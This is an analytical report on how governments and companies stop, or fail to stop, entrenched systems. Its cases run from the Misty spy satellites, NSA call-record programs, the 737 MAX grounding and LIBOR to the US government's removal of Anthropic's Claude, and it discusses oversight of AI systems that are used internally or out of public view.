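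The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order generation temporarily during a war or an emergency. It has since renewed the Campbell order repeatedly and issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, as listed in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

The department argues that parts of the Midwest are short of electricity and power stations, and that Campbell helps to prevent blackouts. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the plant has ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency. A reserve plant can be worth having even in a year when nobody needs it, so the absence of blackouts does not settle the dispute. But the approved closure plan had already considered reliability, so the department needs to show what had changed. President Trump's administration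 also wants to revive the coal industry, which makes its orders weak evidence that the grid depends on these plants.

In September 2026 the appeals court ruled against the department. It held that the department may use its emergency power when inadequate supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate federal action, and that states are otherwise responsible for long-term planning. The department still issued its seventh order for Campbell on 13 November. It disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

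Keeping the plant open is expensive, though reported net costs differ. Utility Dive reported that Consumers Energy spent about $254 million running it under the orders in 2025 and earned $119 million. The company asked to recover the remaining $135 million from customers across MISO's region. Canary Media reported that the company's lawyer later told the appeals court the net cost so far was $43 million, though that figure and the $135 million may not cover the same orders. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company had spent more than $300 million by November 2026.

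Danis (2026), a lawyer whose organisation supported the challenge, writes in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that customers may have to pay even if the courts eventually overturn the orders. Who pays also affects who will fight for a closure. Consumers Energy had planned to shut the plant, but it joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs, and left three states and a group of environmental organisations to argue that the orders were unlawful.

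## How does secrecy keep a program running?

People outside a secret government program usually can't challenge it, because they don't know what it does or what it costs. Whether it stops therefore depends on a small number of officials and legislators. By contrast, when the US Energy Department ordered the Campbell coal plant to stay open, states and environmental groups could read the order, dispute the reasons for it and go to court.

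Misty is the public name for a family of American spy satellites built to be hard to detect. Other countries often know when a US satellite is overhead and can change their behaviour, and in the early 1980s American officials also feared that the Soviet Union might attack satellites. The Reagan administration approved a stealth program in 1983, and the space shuttle Atlantis launched the first Misty satellite in March 1990, according to the National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004). A second followed in 1999. Members of Congress disagreed over the next generation, whose projected cost rose from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion, as the Washington Post revealed in a report quoted in *Rocky Spysat Mystery Solved* (2004).

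### How secrecy protected Misty

Few people knew enough about Misty to object to it. The government kept information about stealth satellites in a special compartment inside a system that was already highly secret. Senators could ask for a briefing, but many apparently had not. In December 2004, Senator Ron Wyden said he wished more of his colleagues knew the details and urged them to come and hear them.

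Critics who knew the details could not repeat them in public. Wyden spoke in the same Senate debate as John D. Rockefeller, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called the program "totally unjustified and very wasteful". Neither senator named it or revealed that it involved satellites. The Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) shows that Rockefeller was considering asking for a closed session the following year so that senators could debate the program properly before voting on it.

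Republican leaders considered disciplining the senators even for these vague remarks, although security officials had approved Rockefeller's wording, according to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007). After newspapers identified the program, the National Reconnaissance Office, which manages American spy satellites, asked for a criminal investigation into the disclosures, according to *Senate Democrats Protest Top Secret Spy Satellite Project* (Democracy Now!, 2004).

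Secrecy also limited who could check whether Misty would work. Before the first launch, a CIA analysis unit judged that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track the satellite. The CIA engineers behind the project did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, which had experience tracking satellites, because so few people were allowed to know about Misty. After the launch, four civilian observers in Europe and Canada worked out the satellite's orbit.

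Reviewers with security clearance did examine the later satellites. Wyden said numerous independent reviews had found that the program did not fill a major gap in intelligence, and that other programs could match it at far lower cost. But he could not publish the reviews, so they could persuade only people already allowed to read them. Cleared reviewers may also find serious faults and still recommend continuing. In 2002, a panel found that a different spy-satellite program, run by Boeing, was far behind schedule and likely to cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than planned, but it advised the government to continue. The government spent two more years and billions more dollars before cancelling the program, according to Physics Today's *Death of a spy satellite program* (2007), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

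Congress listed Misty's funding in a classified part of the annual intelligence bill, which hid the cost from voters and outside experts. By 2004 the program was the biggest single item in the intelligence budget, according to press reports summarised by OODA Loop, although the new satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. When the cost of a secret program doubles, far fewer people are able to complain, though secrecy probably did not cause the rising cost by itself. The estimate for modernising the tax agency's Business Master File more than doubled in public.

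Many of those who did have clearance had something to gain from Misty. Steven Aftergood, who published the newsletter Secrecy News, told Starks that contractors who benefit from a secret program are cleared to know about it, while outside critics are not. Lockheed Martin, reportedly the lead contractor, could therefore discuss the satellites with legislators, but an independent engineer could not. However, people with clearance do not always support a program. The Senate Intelligence Committee had full access to Misty and voted unanimously, two years in a row, to cancel it.

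### Who could stop Misty

The committee could not end the program by itself because the intelligence committees write the bill that authorises programs, while the appropriations committees write the bills that fund them. Negotiators from the House and Senate then settle the differences between their versions. Rockefeller complained that the Senate had voted for two years to end Misty, but the appropriations negotiators had overruled it.

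| Body | Its power over Misty | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee | Writes the Senate's authorisation bill | Tried to cancel the program in 2003 and 2004 |
| House Intelligence Committee | Writes the House's authorisation bill | Supported the program, then moved money away from it in 2007 |
| Appropriations committees | Provide the money | Kept funding it |
| President's administration | Proposes the budget | Requested the money |
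| Director of National Intelligence | Controls spending by the intelligence agencies | Cancelled the program in 2007 |

When Rockefeller and Wyden spoke, the Senate was considering a bill to create the post of Director of National Intelligence. Lewis reports in *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold* that the first director, John Negroponte, was reviewing the Misty stealth satellites in 2005. His successor, Mike McConnell, canceled the program in June 2007. Both men held the same office, so authority alone does not explain McConnell's decision.

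By 2007 several of Misty's supporters had left office, including Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, and Porter Goss, who had chaired the House Intelligence Committee and then run the CIA. American intelligence had also become more concerned with terrorist groups and underground nuclear sites, so a satellite designed to photograph other countries unnoticed was less useful. Heather Wilson, a Republican on the House committee, said that most of the people involved had already concluded that the program should end because of its cost, schedule and performance. She added that other programs could reuse some of the technology, so the government would not lose everything it had spent.

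McConnell announced the decision almost as a joke, at an intelligence conference on workplace diversity. He said he had killed a multibillion-dollar program but, like the senators, did not name it. *Spy Director Ends Program on Satellites* (Mazzetti, 2007) reports that officials later confirmed it was Misty and that he had judged it not worth the cost. Two legislators complained about how he did it, but he had the power to carry out the decision as well as announce it.

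The decision might not last. Peter Hoekstra, the House committee's top Republican, doubted that the program was gone, since its allies in Congress could revive it in a later bill, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. China had also given supporters a new argument that January by destroying one of its own satellites in a test, which made satellites that an enemy could not find look more valuable.

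### A phone program that produced two unique leads

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting almost all the call records held by certain American phone companies. These records show which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) describes how the public reaction surprised the intelligence agencies and led to the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The law banned this bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower program.

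Under the new program, the NSA asked a court to approve a phone number or other identifier linked to international terrorism. Phone companies then supplied records of calls to and from that number, and to and from every number it had been in contact with. If every number had been in contact with 100 others, one approved number would lead to 100 numbers in the first step and up to 10,000 more in the second. In 2018, the NSA collected 434 million records under 14 court orders, or about 31 million per order, though the total included duplicates and numbers that businesses used for marketing.

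This method also multiplied mistakes. If a company supplied a wrong number in the first step, the NSA could request the call records of people who had no connection to the suspect. In mid-2018 the NSA announced "technical irregularities" in some of the data it had received. It could not reliably tell which records it was entitled to keep, so it chose to delete everything it had collected under the program since 2015. It stopped the program in 2019.

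The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, investigated the program with access to classified material. In Klein (2019), *Testimony of Board Chairman Adam I. Klein*, the chairman told senators that the errors were inadvertent, that the board had found no abuse, and that the NSA's decision to stop was well supported by the evidence. The board's 2020 public report put the program's cost at more than $100 million and found that it had given the FBI unique information only twice. Information that isn't unique can still be useful, for example by confirming a lead from elsewhere, but officials had little reason to repair an expensive program that added so little.

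The law also made the program easier to end. Congress had given the NSA this power only for a limited time, and the board did its review before the renewal deadline. Congress let the power lapse in March 2020. With an expiry date, a program's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, whereas its critics would usually have to win one to end it.

### The email program that ended before the public knew

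Until 2011, the NSA also ran a program that collected records of Americans' emails in bulk. In 2009 the executive branch told Congress in a classified briefing that the email and phone programs provided "a vital capability". A briefing in February 2011 called the capability "important". Both briefings described the programs as able to produce intelligence that the NSA could not otherwise get.

Wyden and Mark Udall, another member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, spent much of 2011 asking for evidence that the email program was effective. According to *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*, officials could not provide any, and the agency shut the program down that year. This is the senators' own account of their success, but when the briefings became public in 2013, Wyden noted that senior intelligence officials had since confirmed that the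 program ended because it lacked operational value.

Two persistent senators with security clearance seem to have been enough to end the email program, even though Congress had heard that it was vital. Public pressure cannot have ended it, because officials did not disclose the program until two years after it had stopped. The court that supervised these programs was less able to challenge them. *Wyden, Udall Statement on Intelligence Officials Lack of Understanding* describes the judges as consistently misinformed by the government. In an open court, an opposing lawyer might have disputed the agency's claims. The 2015 law later gave this court a panel of advocates with security clearance, which Klein considered an important reform.

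### Are secret programs harder to stop?

Secrecy seems to have prolonged Misty, because senators who wanted to end it could not make their case to the public or explain it openly to their colleagues. But officials eventually ended both Misty and the 2015 phone program without a public campaign forcing them to, and the email program ended without the public knowing it existed.

Secrecy may even have made these programs easier to stop. Outsiders can't come to depend on a service they don't know exists. Airlines rely on GPS, but Misty had no such outside users, and the email program could disappear without anyone outside government noticing. In the stopping rule, the cost of stopping (C) stays low when few people use a system. Officials can also end a secret program without publicly admitting they were wrong about it, an admission the Post Office would have had to make to end Horizon.

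Whether a secret program continues depends largely on insiders. There may be nobody else who can press them to stop, but they also face fewer protests if they do stop than a minister who closes a public service. An agency may still depend heavily on a secret system, and armed forces that plan operations around one could find it very hard to give up.

The evidence for this is limited. McConnell cancelled satellites that were still under development, and other satellites could do much of their work, so Misty is weak evidence about shutting down a secret system in daily use. The phone program was only partly secret, since Congress had created it by public law and intelligence agencies published yearly figures on it. It also existed in its narrower form only because a leak had caused a public controversy. Press coverage of Misty in 2004 may also have influenced officials, although they did not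 cancel the program until two and a half years later.

The secret programs that the public has heard about also cannot show what share of secret programs ever end. People tend to learn of a program when somebody leaks it, attacks it or closes it. A program that insiders are happy with can continue for decades without the public hearing of it.

### AI out of public view

Governments use some AI in secret, including Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, but companies also use AI models internally before releasing them. A model with no outside customers should be relatively easy to stop, but the company's own engineers may already rely on it. As with Misty, the people best placed to notice a problem often have a reason to continue, because most of them work for a company that hopes to sell the model. The company's managers have clearer authority to stop than the Senate committee had,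 because they do not need anyone else's vote.

Outsiders know little about this use. At a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and "greater visibility into internal deployments". Inspectors with access to a company's internal records could do as Wyden and Udall did in 2011 and ask for evidence withheld from the public.

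The US government has made its testing of AI less visible. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On 1 August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

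Large AI companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were largely left out of the preview. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the established companies. The argument resembles Aftergood's complaint about satellite contractors, since the businesses most affected by the rules can comment on them and independent critics can't. A coalition from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

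The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the rules of the US government's AI testing framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

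There can be good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing the exact tests might help a developer prepare a model to pass them or show an attacker which weaknesses to look for. Those risks are a weaker reason to hide who makes the decisions and what powers they have. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether anyone in government could require a developer to hold back a dangerous model or could only ask.

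## Which heavily used systems have been switched off?

When American officials cancelled the Misty satellites, few people outside government stood to lose a service. But governments and companies have also switched off systems that millions of people were using, though most of those systems later came back.

### Clearing the sky in under three hours

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all take-offs nationwide. Its command centre learned at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and the national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every civilian aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 planes landed without an accident, according to the official commission on the attacks, and the sky was almost empty soon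 after noon.

Nobody had given such an order before, and this was Sliney's first day in the job. USA Today reported in 2002 that when he took the post, he asked about the limits of his authority and a superior told him there were none. He did not wait for the transport secretary or the White House. The order required no new skills, because pilots and controllers land planes every day. Besides preventing further hijackings, the shutdown helped controllers look for them, because any aircraft that failed to obey would stand out.

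Airlines began flying again two days later under tighter security rules. In the meantime travellers drove, took trains or waited, and Canada accepted more than 200 diverted flights. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, although this aid also covered losses from the months of weak demand that followed.

### How long the FAA held out on the 737 MAX

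The same agency was much slower to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond, and Boeing began rewriting the software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the worldwide fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years. The fleet was still small and Boeing expected to finish the fix within months, so the chance of another crash before then must have looked low.

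An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after this crash and 135 days after the first MAX crash, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggesting that the two flights were similar.

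Foreign regulators usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft, but each had the authority to ban the plane from its own airspace, so the FAA's hesitation did not stop them from acting.

US airlines had only about 70 Boeing 737 MAX planes and could use older ones, though they cancelled many flights. Boeing bore much more of the cost, which it estimated at roughly $20 billion. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, with new software and new pilot training. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

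### An afternoon without the website

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 20 October 2026 its maintainers warned of two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. They released the fix the next day. Until then, attackers knew there was something to look for, and most website owners had nothing to install. Alion (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the Wikipedia outage, notes that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not install the fix immediately to consider going offline.

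Operators took hundreds of websites offline over concern about two PHP vulnerabilities. Some governments acted before the fix was released, and companies such as Nintendo also withdrew services (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, and the BBC temporarily limited access to its own (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down several supporting systems, and some readers could not reach the encyclopedia for part of the day. The foundation marked its maintenance complete at 12:30 a.m. UTC on 22 October, though it expected some tools for volunteer developers to take longer (EconoTimes, 2026, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*).

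The Netherlands went further than most countries by taking down DigiD, the login residents use for government services, and two main government portals. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) asks whether this was decisive or needlessly disruptive. The outlet had faced a similar choice on a smaller scale, and its IT specialist took its site offline until he had installed the update.

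Some people in the security industry have since wondered whether they overreacted, a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The feared wave of mass attacks did not come at first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives two likely reasons: the largest hosting companies had received the fix in confidence before the announcement, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Neither reason involves sites going offline, so the lack of early mass attacks is weak evidence that the shutdowns helped. The shutdowns could still have been sensible when the owners ordered them. Amazon found that some attackers had used the flaws before the announcement, and a few hours offline does little harm to most websites, though it does more when people rely on the site to reach a country's public services.

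Owners could not protect servers they had forgotten. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify, told Greig that roughly half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive the fix, and that often nobody is watching them. The owners who paused their sites installed a corrected version and went on depending on PHP as before.

### Japan's reactors stopped one by one

Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011, Japan's 54 reactors generated a little under 30% of its electricity. By May 2012 none of them was running, although no one had ordered a national shutdown.

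Eleven reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake. Most of the others stopped over the next 14 months for routine inspections, which the law required about every 13 months. Utilities customarily asked for the local governor's consent before restarting a reactor, and after Fukushima governors were unwilling to give it. The national government also demanded new safety tests. Prime Minister Naoto Kan intervened directly at one plant, Hamaoka, which is in an area at high risk of earthquakes. He had no legal power to close it, so he asked its owner to, and the company agreed within days.

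Routine inspections thus reversed the usual advantage of a running system, because each reactor stayed off unless someone decided to restart it. The expiry date on the American phone-records program had a similar effect.

Japan replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning more imported gas, oil and coal in existing power stations. Fossil fuels' share of its electricity rose from roughly 60% to almost 90%. The government estimated that the extra fuel cost 3.6 trillion yen, or about $36 billion at the time, in fiscal year 2013 alone. In the summer of 2011 it also required large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15%.

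Customers paid much of this through higher bills. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident itself. The comparison leaves out any accident the shutdown prevented, and nobody knows how likely one was. Their estimate still implies that the shutdown caused deaths, even though the electricity supply held.

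Japan ran two reactors between July 2012 and September 2013 because the government feared summer power shortages around Osaka. The country then had no nuclear power until August 2015, when the first reactor to meet a new regulator's stricter rules restarted. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024. Tokyo Electric, which owns the ruined Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor elsewhere in January 2026. Utilities have decided to dismantle many of Japan's other reactors.

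### Seven years to end an interest rate

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Banks submitted estimates each working day, and an administrator averaged them after dropping the highest and lowest. The result set the interest on mortgages, company loans and financial contracts worth more than $300 trillion. In 2012 regulators revealed that traders had persuaded colleagues to submit false figures that suited their bets. By then the banks were also making few such loans, so even honest submissions involved a lot of guesswork.

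In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the FCA, the British financial regulator, announced that it would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit figures for LIBOR after 2021, giving users more than four years' notice. American and British authorities promoted replacements based on actual overnight loans, called SOFR for dollars and SONIA for sterling. Regulators then pressed banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts. Each loan that used a replacement meant one fewer contract to repair later, so LIBOR became easier to stop as the deadline approached.

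The old contracts were harder to deal with because many ran for decades and did not say what should happen if LIBOR ended for good. Renegotiating each one would have taken too long, and a party that gained from the confusion could have refused. Lawyers and legislators used three methods to get around these problems.

- A trade association for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, published a standard amendment in 2020. A firm that signed it changed its existing contracts with every other firm that had signed.
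- In March 2022 the US Congress passed a law that put a SOFR-based rate into contracts with no workable replacement. It also protected people who made the change from being sued over it.
- A 2021 British law let the FCA require the administrator to keep publishing LIBOR for a time using a formula based on the new rates. Old contracts could refer to this "synthetic" rate without any amendment.

SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because the loans behind it carry less risk. The replacement terms therefore added a fixed amount, set at the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, this was about 0.26 percentage points, so a company that had agreed to pay LIBOR plus 2% would now pay SOFR plus 2.26%. The new rate didn't exactly match the old one, but neither side could expect an obvious windfall from the switch.

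Most versions of LIBOR ended in December 2021. Authorities let the main dollar versions continue until June 2023 because so many old contracts still used them. The last synthetic rates appeared on 30 September 2024, more than seven years after Bailey's speech, and LIBOR has not come back. The banks and their customers paid to find and change the contracts.

### Switching off other people's internet

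Governments regularly cut off internet access during protests, wars, elections and even school exams. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. Myanmar and India accounted for more than half of the 2024 total. Most of these shutdowns did not disconnect a whole country, since the count includes local cuts and blocks on particular services.

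Late on 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian authorities told internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country went offline within hours. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for the first few days. Access returned five days after the shutdown. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million, excluding wider losses to business.

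Exemptions like this make a shutdown less disruptive for the government that orders it. Officials can stay connected while shopkeepers are unable to take card payments and families are unable to reach one another. Afghanistan's Taliban government was less selective when it cut the internet nationwide for about two days in 2025, disrupting banks and flights as well as the public. In Indian-administered Kashmir, the authorities withheld high-speed mobile internet for 18 months from August 2019.

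In the stopping rule, a ruler who mainly fears losing power treats the protest as a very large harm and counts only a small part of the harm the shutdown does to everyone else. The ruler's threshold for a shutdown is therefore far too low, like that of the safety regulator who would stop the benefits computer too readily. These shutdowns show that someone who would suffer little from losing a system may switch it off even when many people depend on it. The decision may be bad even for the ruler. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that Egypt's shutdown helped the protests spread, because people left home to find out what was happening. Mubarak resigned nine days after access returned.

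### What the shutdowns had in common

| System | What prompted the stop | Who had authority | Substitute | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace | Attacks in progress | One national agency | Little for long trips | Airlines, travellers and taxpayers |
| 737 MAX | Two crashes | A regulator in each country | Other aircraft | Boeing and airlines |
| Websites using PHP | Warning of attacks | Each site's owner | Usually waiting | Owners and users |
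| Japan's reactors | Nuclear disaster | Split between several bodies | Fossil fuels and saving power | Utilities and customers |
| LIBOR | Scandal and a thin market | Mainly one regulator | SOFR, SONIA and others | Banks and their customers |
| National internet | Usually unrest or conflict | The government | Very little | The public |

No single condition explains all six cases. A visible disaster helped in several, but the owners of PHP websites acted on a warning. The airspace order could be given within minutes because one authority was clearly in charge. Japan's reactors stopped because authority was divided and several people had to agree to restart them. In the United States, divided authority kept Misty going. The effect of divided authority depends on whether a system keeps running or stays off when nobody agrees.

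Substitutes mattered more for long stops than for short ones. Travellers could wait two days for a flight, but Japan could not have gone years without nearly 30% of its electricity. In every case except some of the websites, whose owners gave up their own service, the stop mainly burdened people other than those who ordered it. This made the stops easier to order, but not necessarily better decisions.

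LIBOR was the only one of the six to end for good and the only one with a long timetable. After Fukushima, Germany also set dates for closing its reactors. It closed eight in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. Japan never decided to give up nuclear power permanently, and it restarted many of its reactors. A long timetable gives users time to stop relying on a system, but it doesn't help with a danger that is a week away. An institution may therefore need a way to pause a system quickly in an emergency and a separate, slower plan for retiring it.

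This section includes only systems that somebody stopped, so it doesn't show how often institutions stop systems that become dangerous. The conditions also don't guarantee a shutdown. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, even though the disaster was visible, the FAA had clear authority, airlines had other planes, and most of the cost would have fallen on Boeing.

### How often do government agencies die?

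A less selective test is to count how many institutions in a large group end. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman identified 175 organisations that existed within US government departments in 1923. By 1973, 27 of them, or about 15%, had ceased to exist. Kaufman calculated that businesses failed at about twice the yearly rate of these organisations.

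By contrast, the political scientist David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of federal agencies created from 1946 onwards had ended by 1997. Agencies were more likely to end when their creators' political opponents came to power.

Much of the difference comes from which agencies each man counted. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, many of them already decades old, and missed any that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included the short-lived ones. He also included independent agencies outside the departments, which Kaufman left out.

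Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, of which five close after five years and five last forever. After 20 years it has 100 permanent agencies and 25 that will close. A researcher who starts with those 125 will find that only 20% close, while one who follows every agency from its creation will find that 50% do. Both figures are correct, but 20% is a better estimate of the chance that an established agency will close, and 50% of the chance that a new one will.

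How a study defines an agency's death also matters. A government may abolish an agency but give its staff and work to another, so the service continues. An agency may also survive but drop one of its programs. Neither study therefore measures how often governments switch off the computers or services that people depend on.

The two figures fit Collingridge's view that a technology gets harder to stop as it becomes established, but they do not prove it. Older agencies may survive because more people have come to rely on them. They may also survive because the weak agencies closed early, leaving the useful or popular ones. In the example with ten agencies a year, no agency becomes harder to close as it ages, yet the old ones rarely close.

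## What happened when deployed AI was ordered off?

In three cases in 2025 and 2026, people lost access to AI models they were already using. The first was a customer removal. The US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and they took it out of their work while Anthropic's other customers kept it. The other two were provider cut-offs. Anthropic disabled two newer models for all its customers after a separate government order. OpenAI removed a popular model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT, brought it back within days and retired it six months later.

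### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model the Defense Department allowed on classified networks. The department's terms of use permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

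Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their basic rights. It added that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission (Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026)).

The department held that elected leaders and the military should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also worried about its dependence on Anthropic. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, a data-analysis company that provides Claude to the military, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called this a routine inquiry. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a warning that Claude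 might not be available for the next raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department's leaders realised they relied on one software provider "without another alternative". Michael also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits only if the department called for permission in real time, which would be a serious burden in the middle of an attack.

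On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was too important for the military to lose, even though the first implied that it was too dangerous to keep.

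Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called Anthropic's limits reasonable, and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, suggested that most of the industry shared them (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

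### A few days for some agencies, seven months for another

Many civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the order, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from an AI service it runs for other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week. On 2 March, after announcing that it would disable Claude, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would normally want to do before ordering a shutdown. The agreement to supply Claude across the civilian government was only six months old, so many offices had probably not yet come to depend on it.

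The Defense Department had used Claude for longer and built more around it. Programmers there wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained instructions and automated sequences of tasks made with Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven for a different model, a person familiar with the matter said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

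A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that replacing the model itself is quick. The rest takes longer because engineers have to disconnect each integration separately, the new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network, and users have to learn its weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Switching between two equally good models can therefore be risky for a time.

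The United States was also at war with Iran, and the military continued to use Claude to help identify possible targets there. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition needed (Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026)).

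A department memo dated 6 March set a 180-day deadline and told officials to start with critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It also allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical work with no viable alternative (Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026)). The kind of work officials were told to start with was therefore also the most likely to qualify for an exemption.

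Many staff did not want to comply. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others complied and went back to searching large datasets by hand, with programs such as Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

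The deadline also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo on 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. This was hard because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that one of its programs relies on Claude.

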